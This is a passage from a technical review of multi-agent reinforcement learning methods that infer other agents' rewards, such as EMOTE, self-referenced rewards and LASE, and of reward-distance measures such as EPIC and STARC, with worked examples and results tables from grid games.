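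Relative entropy IRL did about as well as E-Feature. Senadeera and colleagues say it led to more of the others' pellets being eaten, but the difference is 0.02 pellets for one agent and 0.01 for the other. The rewards from relative entropy IRL were scaled by the ℓ1 rule, so that rule doesn't always lead to bad behaviour.

### Doors and weapons

The other four games use the Sympathy Framework, in which the weight w varies. Assistive 1 and Assistive 2 resemble the first and second versions of the door game, and the learner opens the door by stepping on a button.

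In the adversarial games, the independent agent can harm the learner by coming within one square of it. The learner then loses 50 points and the game ends. If the learner steps on a button, the roles reverse for a while, and the learner can earn 10 points by harming the independent agent. The learner also gets 20 points per pellet and 30 for collecting them all. In Adversarial 1 both agents collect pellets, while in Adversarial 2 the independent agent only hunts.

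| Learner | Opened the door, Assistive 1 | Opened the door, Assistive 2 | Harmed the other agent, Adversarial 1 | Harmed the other agent, Adversarial 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.44 ± 0.15 | 0.09 ± 0.07 | 0.50 ± 0.15 | 0.29 ± 0.13 |
| Sympathy baseline | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.17 ± 0.10 | 0.45 ± 0.15 | 0.12 ± 0.09 |
| E-Feature | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.40 ± 0.15 | 0.24 ± 0.12 | 0.10 ± 0.08 |
| E-Image | 0.83 ± 0.11 | 0.38 ± 0.15 | 0.17 ± 0.10 | 0.12 ± 0.09 |
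| Hand-coded benchmark | 1 ± 0 | 0.19 ± 0.11 | 0.10 ± 0.07 | 0.03 ± 0.02 |

The same learners won the following shares of their games:

| Learner | Assistive 1 | Assistive 2 | Adversarial 1 | Adversarial 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.80 ± 0.11 | 0.89 ± 0.08 | 0.46 ± 0.15 | 0.73 ± 0.13 |
| Sympathy baseline | 0.93 ± 0.05 | 0.92 ± 0.06 | 0.26 ± 0.13 | 0.31 ± 0.14 |
| E-Feature | 0.93 ± 0.05 | 0.94 ± 0.05 | 0.40 ± 0.15 | 0.44 ± 0.15 |
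| E-Image | 0.92 ± 0.06 | 0.92 ± 0.06 | 0.41 ± 0.15 | 0.47 ± 0.15 |
| Hand-coded benchmark | 0.93 ± 0.05 | 0.92 ± 0.06 | 0.34 ± 0.14 | 0.33 ± 0.14 |

EMOTE's best results are in Adversarial 1, where the harm rate fell from 0.45 with the baseline to 0.24 with E-Feature and 0.17 with E-Image. Only E-Image's interval doesn't overlap with the baseline's. In Assistive 2, both versions opened the door more often than the baseline, at rates of 0.40 and 0.38 against 0.17. But their intervals slightly overlap with the baseline's, and the door still stayed shut in most games. In Assistive 1, E-Image opened the door less often than the baseline, and the intervals don't overlap. The harm rates in Adversarial 2 are almost the same.

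In eight comparisons of considerate behaviour (two versions of EMOTE in four games), one result is clearly better than the baseline's and one is clearly worse. Both versions improved on the baseline in the same two games, which is some evidence in EMOTE's favour, but the overall evidence that it makes a learner more considerate is weaker than the averages suggest.

### Why the baseline did worse

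Senadeera and colleagues suspect that ℓ1 scaling caused the baseline's poor result in Adversarial 1, though both versions of the paper say only "We expect". Scaling can't have created the imbalance in the baseline's weights, which were far too large for steps and button presses. It could have made the result worse, because those two weights use up most of the total that ℓ1 scaling allows and leave very little for pellets and harm.

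Another possible cause is the varying weight w, which the baseline computes from two sets of values that may be in different units. With EMOTE, both sets come from the learner's own Q. Switching to EMOTE therefore changes the inferred rewards, their scale and w at once. To separate these effects, one could run the baseline with a different k, or with w computed from rescaled scores. Senadeera and colleagues report neither test.

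### When the benchmark does worse than EMOTE

The hand-coded benchmark did not always outperform EMOTE, even though it encodes the analogy that EMOTE is supposed to discover. It caused the least harm in both adversarial games but won both less often than EMOTE. In Assistive 2 it opened the door in 19% of games, about half as often as EMOTE. The intervals overlap in all these cases.

In the preprint, Senadeera and colleagues suggest that EMOTE did better because it usually turned the learner's pellets into floor, whereas the benchmark turned them into the other agent's pellets. The learner has seen far more floor, so its values there should be more accurate.

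The rewritten states from Assistive 2 suggest that EMOTE may have opened the door more often because it mistook what the independent agent was after. EMOTE sometimes turned the button, which is in front of the door, into one of the learner's own pellets. The independent agent often walks that way to reach the pellet behind the door, and a pellet on the button's square would explain its path. This mistake could have made an open door look more valuable, and in the preprint EMOTE infers a slightly positive reward for the door opening. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it shows why a learner's helpful behaviour is weak evidence that it has inferred the right reward.

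### Is the inferred reward unique?

Senadeera and colleagues claim that EMOTE infers a unique reward function. They argue that each action-value function corresponds to exactly one reward function, so once the learner's Q has converged, the inferred reward must converge too. That correspondence holds if the dynamics and γ are fixed, but the ambiguity in IRL comes from the earlier step of inferring action values from behaviour. In EMOTE, many rewritten states can lead the learner to the same action while having different values.

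Suppose the other agent is two steps from a green pellet and walks towards it. If the network replaces the green pellet with a red one, the step is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 to the learner, and the next state is worth 10. The inferred reward for the step is then 8 − 0.9 × 10 = −1, the same as the learner's own.

But the learner would take the same step if the red pellet were three steps away. If the network put it there in the first state but in the right place in the next one, the step would be worth 6.2 and its inferred reward would be 6.2 − 9 = −2.8. The behaviour loss hardly distinguishes between these two rewritten states. The reconstruction loss favours changing the pellet's colour, which alters one cell, over moving it, which alters two.

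That preference is sensible, but it concerns how similar two pictures are, not what the other agent wants. It also depends on how the designer encodes the grid. If the codes for floor, red pellets and green pellets are 0, 1 and 5, turning green into red adds 4 to the difference, while turning red into floor adds only 1. With other codes, or another δ, the same behaviour could lead to a different estimate.

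The experiments show some of this ambiguity. In Assistive 1, EMOTE left the button unchanged in some states and turned it into a door or one of the independent agent's pellets in others. Senadeera and colleagues reasonably point out that none of these objects means anything to the learner, so the differences may matter little. The sizes of the inferred rewards also varied between E-Feature and E-Image, although both were applied to the same kind of agent.

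EMOTE still narrows the choice a great deal. In the cascaded method, the classifier could add 5 to all the scores in one state without affecting its predictions. EMOTE can do this only if it finds a similar-looking state that is worth 5 more to the learner. This constraint probably explains why its inferred rewards were similar in the two assistive games, while the baseline's weight for the door changed sign. But part of this consistency comes from the test's design, because Senadeera and colleagues gave the learner the same rewards in both games and EMOTE derives its estimates from those.

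### Where the common scale comes from

The second claim is that the inferred rewards are on a similar scale to the learner's. This is true by construction. Suppose that the network makes the same substitution in every state, such as swapping red and green, and that the game then plays out as it would for the learner. Leaving chance aside, the inverted Bellman equation gives

R̂(s, a) = Q(sₑ, a) − γ max Q(s′ₑ, a′) = R(sₑ, a)

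The inferred reward is the learner's own reward with the labels changed. The learner infers that a green pellet is worth 10 to the other agent because a red one is worth 10 to the learner.

Now suppose that a green pellet is really worth 20 to the other agent and each empty step −2. Doubling all its rewards need not change its behaviour, so EMOTE can receive the same states and actions as before, rewrite them in the same way, and again infer 10 and −1. The learner would then count the other agent's pellets at half their value, even though w = 0.5 is meant to give both agents equal weight.

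The common scale comes from the assumption that the agents are *analogous*. In the conference version, this means that for every feature one agent values, there is a corresponding feature that the other values "to a similar degree", so the common scale is part of the definition. In the preprint, two features are analogous if swapping them in a state would lead the learner to act as the other agent did. An observer can check this against behaviour, but it doesn't specify how much either agent values the features. For example, behaviour can support the claim that liquorice is to you what chocolate is to me, but not the claim that we enjoy them equally.

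EMOTE's assumption is still more specific than the ℓ1 rule's, because it matches individual events rather than only the totals. Pac-Man's penalty for dying should therefore affect only whatever corresponds to dying for the ghost. Matching is easier to defend for some events than for others. Two similar robots probably have about as much to lose from a collision, while two people may care very differently about the same hobby. Before developing EMOTE, Senadeera considered separating rewards that both agents share, such as the penalty for being harmed, from those that belong to each agent's own task.

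The agent's mistakes can also affect the estimate. The behaviour loss sets β to 1 in the learner's units, so it is lowest when the learner would make mistakes as often as the other agent does. For an agent with the yellow agent's error rate, the best gap between the right action and the others is again 2.83 points. A red pellet next to the agent gives a gap of 3.8, and one two steps away gives 3.42. The behaviour loss is therefore slightly lower when the learner imagines the pellet further away, where it would value the situation at 8 instead of 10. The reconstruction loss counteracts this, but an agent that makes more mistakes could still look slightly less keen than one that makes fewer.

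Senadeera and colleagues judge the inferred rewards partly by whether they resemble the learner's own. EMOTE is bound to do well on this test, whatever the independent agent's true rewards are. It would be more informative to double the independent agent's rewards, or halve the weight it gives to pellets relative to steps, and check whether the estimate changes.

### What the rewritten states reveal

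One advantage of EMOTE is that a person can look at the rewritten states and see which analogies the network has found. The independent agent's pellets usually took on the colour of the learner's pellets, and the learner's own pellets usually became floor. If the network had turned the independent agent's pellets into walls, a person could have noticed the mistake before the learner acted on the result.

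The most impressive example is the button in the adversarial games. Its status is 0 when the independent agent is the hunter and 1 when the learner is. In Adversarial 1, E-Feature changed a true status of 0 to 0.76 on average, and a true status of 1 to 0.24. The network had learned that the independent agent, when hunted, behaves as the learner does when hunted. Both versions of EMOTE also inferred a strongly negative reward for the independent agent being harmed, which the baseline failed to do in Adversarial 1. This doesn't establish how negative that reward should be, because the estimate is based on the 50 points that the learner loses.

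### Goals without a counterpart

Senadeera and colleagues say EMOTE would suit two football teams, to whom scoring a goal means the same thing, or a vacuuming robot and a mopping robot. They say it would struggle in two kinds of case.

In the first case, the other agent has more complex goals than the learner. For example, the other agent might get 10 points for a green pellet and 3 for a blue one, while the learner cares only about red pellets. The network can turn a blue pellet into a red one, worth 10 to the learner, or into floor, worth nothing, but no object is worth 3 to the learner. A robot that used EMOTE to understand a person would often have this problem.

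In the second, the agents' goals have too little in common, as when the learner collects objects and the other agent explores. An explorer heads for places it hasn't seen, and no arrangement of objects is likely to make the learner do the same for long.

A difference in abilities can cause a similar problem, because the learner's Q values a position by what the learner could do there. Standing beside a button is useful to an agent that can press it, but the yellow agent can't. The hand-coded benchmark therefore hides the button, and EMOTE has to learn to do the same.

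EMOTE also needs access to what the other agent sees and a separate Imagination Network for each agent it models. Senadeera and colleagues leave to future work games in which every agent is learning or the agents see only part of the state.

Senadeera and colleagues presented EMOTE at the AI conference IJCAI in August 2024, and it seems that no one has published an independent test of it yet. *Artificial Empathy* also uses a trained agent as a guide to other agents, but it aims to identify which parts of an environment are agents and reconstruct their policies, which doesn't require a common scale. The method of Mohamed and colleagues is closer to EMOTE because each agent judges other agents' experiences by its own standards, but the agent does this with a learned model of its own reward and doesn't rewrite the state first.

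## Using the learner's own reward model in place of the other agent's

An agent that has eaten plenty of apples can recognise when another agent eats one, and it knows what an apple is worth to itself. Mohamed and colleagues build on this by having each agent train a model to predict its own reward from what it observed, what it did and what it observed next. The agent then applies the model to another agent's observations and actions, and treats the prediction as that agent's reward.

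This self-referenced estimate doesn't use the other agent's choices as evidence of what it wants. If another agent walks past an apple, an IRL method counts that as evidence that the agent doesn't much want apples, while a self-referenced agent records only that the step earned no reward. The self-referenced estimate therefore needs no softmax rule, no β and no assumption that the other agent acts well. All the agents in these experiments are still learning, which would cause errors in most IRL methods, but the self-referenced estimate assigns the same reward for eating an apple however skilled the agent is.

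An agent that uses its own reward model to estimate another agent's reward can't discover that the other has different goals, such as the yellow agent's interest in yellow pellets. Bussmann and colleagues' method has the same drawback. The estimate matches the other agent's true reward only if both agents receive the same reward for the same events, as they do in the main experiments. In those experiments, each agent also receives the others' observations during training. Each observation is centred on the agent it belongs to, so a reward model trained from one position works from any other.

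### From estimates to preferences

Agent i keeps a running total for each agent j, as Hughes and colleagues did with true rewards. On every move it updates

e_j ← m e_j + R̂_j

where R̂_j is the estimated reward and m, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly old rewards fade. The agent then adds one of three social terms to its own reward:

- benevolent: h × (the average of the others' totals)
- proportional, usually called social value orientation: h × (cos φ × its own total + sin φ × the others' average)
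- inequity-averse: −p × (how far it is behind the others, on average) − q × (how far it is ahead)

Small weights can have large effects because a reward stays in the total for many moves. With m = 0.9, one apple adds 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 over time. If an agent's only partner has eaten nothing and q = 0.2, the agent gains 1 point by eating an apple but loses 0.2 × 10 = 2 points by being ahead afterwards, so it should not eat the apple.

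A running total also misjudges agents whose work has yet to bring a reward. In the game Clean Up, apples grow only if somebody cleans the river, and cleaning earns nothing. An agent that has just eaten looks far ahead of one that has just cleaned, although the cleaning will bring more apples. The *look-ahead* replaces e_j with

x_j = e_j + [(1 − γ)/(1 − m)] γ V(s′_j)

where s′_j is agent j's next position and V is agent i's own critic, which estimates the future return from a position. With γ = 0.99 and m = 0.9, the critic's value counts for about a tenth. If an eater has a total of 1 and a cleaner 0, and the critic values their next positions at 20 and 28, the totals become 2.98 and 2.77. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.21. If the critic valued both positions equally, the gap would stay at 1, so the look-ahead helps the cleaner only if the critic prefers the cleaner's position.

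### The reward or the policy update

In the method described so far, Self-Referenced Reward, the social term becomes part of the reward the agent learns from. The alternative, Self-Referenced Advantage, leaves the reward alone and changes the policy update. The update normally makes an action more likely if things went better afterwards than the critic expected. Over a single step, agent i's score for agent j's move is

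R̂_j + γ V(s′_j) − V(s_j)

A benevolent agent adds h times the others' average score to its own score before updating its policy. Suppose one agent loses 1 point by pulling a lever while another gains 10 by walking through the door, and the critic predicted 0 points in both cases. The scores are −1 and 10, so pulling becomes more likely if h is above 0.1.

In practice, Mohamed and colleagues first standardise each agent's scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. If the means are zero and the standard deviations are 0.5 and 4, scores of −1 and 10 become −2 and 2.5, and h has to be above 0.8. This applies the variance rule for choosing k again to every batch of data, so it too hides real differences in how much each agent stands to gain or lose.

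Whether the estimate works better in the reward or in the policy update depends on the agent's social preference. An inequity-averse agent needs it in the reward, where being ahead lowers its return. In the policy update, being ahead only shifts weight from the agent's own score to the others' scores, so the agent has little reason to stop getting ahead. Benevolent agents generally did better with the estimate in the policy update, though the effect weakens in larger groups because the agent averages over more scores.

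### Escape Room

Mohamed and colleagues tuned each learner on three random seeds, then trained it from scratch on eight new ones. In Escape Room with five agents, three must pull the lever at once for the other two to leave, so the highest possible total reward is 2 × 10 − 3 = 17. Benevolent agents using true rewards reached 17, as did inequity-averse agents using self-referenced rewards and the look-ahead. Benevolent agents that used the estimate in the policy update averaged 15.7.

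Without the look-ahead, benevolent agents whose reward included the estimate stayed at zero. They never pulled the lever, so no agent reached an open door, and their reward models had no example of the 10 points to learn from.

In the groups that escaped, the same three agents lost a point in every game. Mohamed and colleagues therefore gave each agent a record of everyone's estimated returns over past games and used it to reduce the agent's gains if it had been ahead. The worst-off inequity-averse agent then gained 1.27 points per game instead of losing 1, but the total fell to 13.1.

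The loss came from poor coordination. Each agent pulled the lever on the first move about 35% of the time. If the agents chose independently, exactly three of the five would pull it 18% of the time, which matches the observed rate. In a check with benevolent agents, replacing the private ledgers with one shared ledger of true returns hardly changed the total, so better estimates would probably not have helped.

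### Clean Up

Hughes and colleagues, who introduced Clean Up, found that aversion to being ahead led agents to share the cleaning if enough of them had this aversion. In Harvest, where agents have to leave some apples so that more grow back, aversion to being behind worked better because it gave agents a reason to punish those who took too many, and it was enough for one agent in five to have it.

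Mohamed and colleagues measure both the number of apples and how evenly the agents share them. Their measure of Nash welfare here is the geometric mean of the agents' returns, with 1 added to each return first and subtracted from the result. Two agents with 100 apples each have a Nash welfare of 100, while agents with 200 and 0 have one of about 13. The results for five agents, tuned for the largest total, were:

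| Learner | Apples | Nash welfare | Poorest agent's apples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 248 ± 198 | 37 | 5 |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 1,530 ± 289 | 70 | 0 |
| Benevolent, estimate in the reward | 1,512 ± 140 | 85 | 0 |
| Benevolent, estimate in the policy update | 1,286 ± 141 | 214 | 83 |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 964 ± 107 | 178 | 96 |
| Inequity-averse, estimate in the reward, with look-ahead | 1,353 ± 93 | 270 | 252 |

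Benevolent agents with true rewards split into eaters and cleaners, with the two poorest doing 96% of the cleaning. The self-referenced inequity-averse agents harvested about 12% less, a difference within the uncertainty, but they shared the apples far more evenly, with each eating roughly a fifth.

Whether agents share depends more on their preference and on where the estimate of the other agent's reward is used than on self-reference, which isn't enough on its own. Benevolent agents with the estimate in their reward divided the apples about as unequally as those using the true rewards.

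More surprisingly, inequity-averse agents did better with estimates than with true rewards, and nobody has isolated the cause. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that true rewards exaggerate an eater's advantage over a cleaner. But the self-referenced agents also had the look-ahead, which doubled their harvest. Without it, they would have gathered fewer apples than the agents with true rewards. The look-ahead can't be the whole explanation, though, because with seven agents the self-referenced learner gathered 1,069 apples even without it, against 345 with true rewards. With three agents, the average was higher with true rewards.

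### Commons Harvest

Commons Harvest is a version of Harvest with seven agents. Apples grow back faster near other apples, and a patch that loses its last apple never recovers. Each agent can also fire a beam, losing 1 point per shot, and an agent hit by the beam loses 50 points.

Agents that used true rewards had the highest totals here, scoring 744 with a proportional preference and 657 with a benevolent one. The best self-referenced learner, which was benevolent and used the estimate in the policy update, scored 416. Selfish agents scored 211.

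The estimates are probably weaker in this game. The reward model uses image features that the agent learned for choosing actions, not for recognising rewards. Training also minimises squared error, so missing a beam hit completely counts 50² = 2,500 times as much as missing an apple. The model can therefore seem accurate overall but recognise apples poorly, and apples are most of what the agents need to know about one another. Averaging over six other agents' scores may also have weakened the policy update.

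Most agents did not benefit from the higher total. One of the benevolent agents with true rewards took about 560 of the 657 points, and Nash welfare was only 6, compared with 36 for the self-referenced learner. But a control that ignored the other agents and only rescaled its own reward reached 42, so high Nash welfare in this game isn't evidence of concern for others.

Inequity-averse agents with true rewards averaged −1,935. Only the beam can produce a total that low, so some groups must have spent much of the game firing at one another.

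### When agents see only part of the map

In another test, each agent saw only the 15 × 15 cells around it. In Clean Up, benevolent agents that used the estimate in the policy update still gathered about 1,280 apples, but the inequity-averse agents, which had shared well earlier, gathered none.

The reward estimates were accurate, so they did not cause the problem. Their correlation with the true rewards stayed between 0.98 and 0.99, and even agents that earned almost nothing estimated the few rewards they received to within 0.01 on average.

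The look-ahead caused the failure. Without it, the self-referenced agents gathered 111 apples. When Mohamed and colleagues added it to inequity-averse agents with true rewards, those agents gathered nothing either. Similar agents without it gathered 573 apples.

Every observation contains the whole map with the full view, but with the small window a cleaner may see mostly waste while an eater is surrounded by apples. If the critic assigns their positions values of 10 and 30, the look-ahead adds about 2 to the gap instead of reducing it. An agent that dislikes being ahead then stops eating, even though the gap may not exist.

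### Agents that value apples differently

In all these tests, an apple was worth the same to every agent. To test unequal values, Mohamed and colleagues made an apple worth 2 points instead of 1 for two of the five agents in Clean Up. They kept the settings they had chosen for equal values and trained on the same eight seeds.

A self-referenced agent can't detect that other agents value apples differently. A low-value agent counts everyone's apples at 1, which halves its estimate of high-value agents' rewards, and a high-value agent counts them at 2, which doubles its estimate of low-value agents' rewards.

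The self-referenced learners still did well. Their totals were similar to those of the learners with true rewards, and their poorest agents ended up with more:

| Preference | Poorest agent's return, true rewards | Poorest agent's return, self-referenced |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolent | 1 | 101 |
| Proportional | 16 | 121 |
| Inequity-averse | 117 | 224 |

No learner divided the apples by value. The high-value agents ate about as many as the others, so they earned about twice as much, whether or not the agents knew the true rewards. With true rewards, the low-value agents did slightly more of the cleaning, but this difference varied too much between seeds to count as an effect. The self-referenced inequity-averse agents split the apples and the work almost equally on every seed. With true rewards, the division varied widely, and in some runs one agent ate more than 700 apples.

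Benevolent agents that knew the true values had a good reason to leave the cleaning to low-value agents. Suppose two agents do all the cleaning and the other three eat 400 apples each. The group earns 800 + 800 + 400 = 2,000 points if both cleaners are low-value agents, but only 1,200 if both are high-value agents. Knowing the values didn't help, perhaps because an agent can't swap roles on its own, and in the groups with the poorest cleaners the roles formed early in training and then stayed fixed.

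The test shows that agents can cooperate when their estimates are wrong by a factor of two. It doesn't show that an accurate scale is unnecessary, because the agents with accurate information didn't use it. Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a better test, with inequity-averse agents that know the true rewards and are heavily penalised for being ahead. If all agents harvested the same amount, the high-value agents would be well ahead and should respond by eating less. This test may be hard to run, because in the original game, where values were equal, a strong penalty for being ahead made agents that knew the true rewards stop eating altogether.

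Differences of scale clearly affected behaviour in Demir and colleagues' version of Harvest, where five agents earned 0.5 points per apple, five earned 1.5, and all knew the true rewards. The low earners who stopped moving under inequity aversion faced a large penalty for being behind. With a proportional preference that aimed at equal rewards, low earners fired their beams mainly at the high earners because this narrowed the gap.

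Demir and colleagues' revised method judges each agent within its own range of rewards. It also adjusts how strongly different types of agent respond to inequality, and lets agents learn about distant agents through those they can see. Both groups harvested more cooperatively with all these changes, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rescaling rewards.

Here the true rewards caused the problem, because they made the low earners appear to be falling behind even when everyone harvested equally. Self-referenced agents would probably have avoided this, since each would count all the apples at its own value. That is an advantage if the designer wants agents to have equal numbers of apples rather than equal rewards. Only equal rewards require an accurate common scale.

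### Giving rewards away

Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, avoid estimating other agents' rewards at all. Their method, LASE, lets each agent give away part of its own reward, and decides how much by asking how far another agent's action has helped it. The share that goes to agent j is

[Q(actual actions) − expected Q over j's possible actions] / [(N − 1) × (highest Q − lowest Q)]

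where N is the number of agents and Q is the giver's own action-value function. The highest and lowest values are those that j could have brought about by acting differently. If the result is negative, the gift is zero.

The agent predicts j's action by converting its own observation into a guess at what j sees, then predicting what it would do itself in that situation. It trains the conversion with the same kind of trade-off as EMOTE, between predicting j's action and changing the observation as little as possible.

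Suppose there are two agents, and the giver's Q is 8 if its partner cleans the river and 4 if it doesn't. If the giver predicted a 25% chance of cleaning, its expected value was 5, so a partner that cleans receives (8 − 5)/4 = 75% of the giver's reward. If the giver predicted a 90% chance, the partner receives only 10%. The gift depends on how much better the partner's action is than the giver expected, so an agent that always helps eventually gets very little.

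In Cleanup with four agents, Kong and colleagues measured equality as 1 minus the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. LASE scored 0.802, while agents that maximised the group's total reward scored 0.496 but earned more in total. Selfish agents scored 0.824 because they all earned almost nothing. When a LASE agent played with three scripted partners, it gave the most reward to the one that always cleaned and the least to the one that never did.

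The giver needs no scale factor to choose the share, because every term in the formula is in the giver's own units. A common scale is still necessary because the recipient adds the giver's points directly to its own, which makes sense only if a point is worth the same to both.

LASE also measures what another agent does for the giver, not how well that agent is doing. In the door game, the yellow agent can't help the learner, so it would get no gift, and the learner would have no reason to open the door. Self-reference at least lets the learner give weight to agents that can't help it back.

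### Adding inverse reinforcement learning

Mohamed and colleagues suggest combining self-reference with IRL, so that an agent starts with its own reward model as a prior and corrects it using the other agent's behaviour. Nobody seems to have tested this yet, but it would address the main weakness of self-reference. A learner that saw the yellow agent cross the grid for yellow pellets and ignore red ones could stop assuming that everyone likes red.

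The correction would not change the scale, because behaviour does not determine the scale when β is unknown. It could change the relative value of two things, such as an apple and a beam hit, but the unit would still come from the learner's own rewards.

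## Testing an inferred reward and its scale

A learner can play well with a badly wrong estimate of the other agent's reward, so good results in one game don't show that the estimate is right. *DIML* (An and Du, 2026) infers hidden payoff rules from the moves of agents that are still learning. It distinguishes between reproducing the observed behaviour, recovering the incentives behind it, and predicting behaviour under new conditions. An estimate can do the first and fail at the other two. It makes sense to run the checks that need only a record of the other agent's moves before those that need a trained learner.

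### Predicting held-out moves

One way to test the inferred reward is to fit it to some whole games and predict the yellow agent's moves in the others. *Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) uses a simple score, the percentage of visited states in which the learned policy picks the same action as the expert. The yellow agent has four actions and takes its preferred one 85% of the time, so even a perfect model would match only 85% of its moves. The average log-probability of the observed moves is more informative because it also penalises overconfidence. A perfect model of the yellow agent would score −0.59 per move, and guessing evenly among the four actions would score −1.39.

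The predictions have to come from the inferred event weights, because in the cascaded method the classifier may predict very well even if the weights fitted to its scores make no sense. A stricter test is to train a fresh agent on the weights and compare its moves with the record. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) shows how much training a fresh agent can matter. In the paper's maze, an agent trained on the true reward scored −5.19. Two versions of an adversarial IRL method produced policies that scored −5.43 and −5.05, but fresh agents trained on the rewards from the same two runs scored −27.3 and −30.7.

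A small amount of disagreement is normal, since real agents make mistakes. In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) therefore grade a reward's fit, rather than giving a yes-or-no answer, by how close the observed behaviour comes to the best possible return under that reward. If the recorded play would earn 18 points under the estimated reward, the best policy 20 and the worst 0, the shortfall is 2 points, or 10% of the range. Dividing by the range matters because shrinking all the weights also shrinks the shortfall in raw points, and an all-zero reward has no shortfall.

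### Changing the layout or the partner

Suppose an agent can reach A, B or C and prefers them in that order. A reward estimate that ranks them A, C, B predicts its behaviour perfectly as long as the agent can reach A. If A becomes unreachable, the estimate wrongly predicts that the agent will go to C, its least favourite. Gleave and colleagues use this example to explain why good behaviour in one environment is weak evidence that an inferred reward is correct.

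The obvious way to test an inferred reward is to fit it in one layout and predict moves in another. The door game provides a second environment without extra work, because the learner's policy changes during training. One can fit the reward to games from before the learner began opening the door and predict the yellow agent's moves in later games. New partners also provide another environment. Villin and Dimitrakakis point out that if a reward explains an agent's behaviour in one group but not in another, it can't be the right one.

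It also helps to fit the reward separately in each layout and compare the weights, as with the door weight that changed sign between the two versions of the game. A change of sign is a warning but not conclusive, because shaping can change the weights without changing any predictions. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a proof that data from sufficiently different environments can guarantee that a reward transfers to new ones even if the data don't fully identify it. So passing this test justifies using the estimate in similar layouts, but doesn't show that it is the agent's true reward.

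An easier version of the test keeps the layout and changes only the training. If doubling the classifier's training time doubles the weights or moves the step penalty by several points, the weights and penalty come from the arbitrary size and offsets of the classifier's scores rather than from the yellow agent.

### Comparing with a hand-coded reward

Someone who knows the game can usually write down a plausible reward for the other agent. Training the learner on this reward shows what it would do if inference were not a problem. Senadeera and colleagues included this benchmark in every game they used to test EMOTE. In the second assistive game, the learner with ℓ1-scaled rewards rarely opened the door, but a learner trained on the hand-coded reward did hardly better. Part of the difficulty therefore probably lies in the game or in the way the learner combines the rewards, rather than in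 inference.

In a simulation, the experimenter may know the other agent's true reward and can then compare the estimate with it directly. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends distance measures for this comparison because they avoid training a policy. Subtracting one reward from the other wouldn't work, because two rewards that look very different can lead to the same behaviour.

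### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues' measure, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison or EPIC, first removes potential shaping and then computes a correlation. To remove the shaping, it replaces each reward R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + γ × (average reward for moves from s′) − (average reward for moves from s) − γ × (average reward for all moves)

The averages run over actions and next states drawn from fixed distributions, whether or not the game allows those moves. The earlier door example shows how the terms cancel. With a potential of 10 on the open door and γ = 0.9, shaping adds 9 when the door opens, −1 while it stays open, 0 while it stays shut and −10 if it closes again. If all four are equally likely, the average is 4.5 from a shut door, −5.5 from an open one and −0.5 overall. For the move that opens the door, the formula gives

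9 + 0.9 × (−5.5) − 4.5 − 0.9 × (−0.5) = 0

so nothing remains of the shaping.

The distance is then √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of moves. It runs from 0 for a perfect positive correlation to 1 for a perfect negative one. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that when a reward depends only on the state an agent moves into, the adjustment only subtracts a constant, so correlating the original rewards gives the same distance.

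Suppose the yellow agent steps onto floor, small pellets and large pellets equally often. One estimate makes every reward a hundred times too small. Another has the right reward values but swaps those of the two pellet types.

| | Floor | Small pellet | Large pellet | EPIC distance from the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| A hundred times too small | −0.01 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0 |
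| Pellets mixed up | −1 | 9 | 4 | 0.5 |

The second row correlates perfectly with the true reward, so its distance is zero. The last row has a correlation of 0.5 with the true reward, so its distance is √((1 − 0.5)/2) = 0.5.

### STARC

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances with three steps: adjust each reward to remove differences that don't affect how it ranks policies, divide by a measure of its size, and measure how far apart the results are. One of their adjustments replaces the reward for taking action a in state s with

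(average reward) − V(s) + γ × (average V(s′))

where V is the value of each state under some fixed policy, such as moving at random, and the averages use the game's real transition probabilities.

If the game ends after the yellow agent has chosen a square, random choice earns 4 on average, and subtracting this turns the true rewards into −5, 0 and 5. Dividing by their length, √50, gives −0.71, 0 and 0.71. The mixed-up estimate gives −0.71, 0.71 and 0, a straight-line distance of 1 from the true reward. The estimate that is a hundred times too small becomes −0.05, 0 and 0.05. Its length is √50/100, and dividing by that gives the same numbers as for the true reward.

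A STARC distance is zero only if both rewards rank all policies in the same order. A small distance limits how much an agent can lose by following the wrong reward, as a fraction of the range between the best and worst returns under the true one. EPIC has no guarantee of this form. The correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.86 for a STARC measure and 0.78 for EPIC, over 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. Skalse and colleagues leave multi-agent environments to future work.

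### A perfect score with the wrong scale

Suppose the large pellet is behind the door, the learner loses 1 point by opening it, and w = 0.5 and k = 1. Ignoring the yellow agent's steps, opening the door adds the following to the composite reward:

- with the true reward, −0.5 + 4.5 = 4
- with the estimate that is a hundred times too small, −0.5 + 0.045 = −0.455
- with the pellets mixed up, −0.5 + 2 = 1.5

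The door stays shut under the estimate with a perfect score and opens under the one with the worse score. EPIC and STARC both ignore scale by design, so this result isn't a flaw in either. STARC's guarantee also covers only an agent that follows the estimate alone, not one that adds the estimate to another reward. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) instead compares how two rewards rank whole trajectories, but rankings don't change with scale either.

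If the experimenter knows both true rewards in a common unit, a simple remedy is to measure the distance between the true and estimated composite rewards. For the choice between leaving the door shut and opening it, the true composite values are 0 and 4, and the estimated values are 0 and −0.455. Their correlation is −1, so the EPIC distance is 1, the largest possible.

### How far to trust the distances

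The choice of moves can greatly change the measured distance between two rewards. Gleave and colleagues built a reward that matches the true one everywhere except near a false target, where it is higher than at the real goal. The EPIC distance between the two rewards was almost zero on moves by an expert, who never goes near the false target, but about 0.4 on a mixture of expert and random moves. Agents trained on this reward did very badly.

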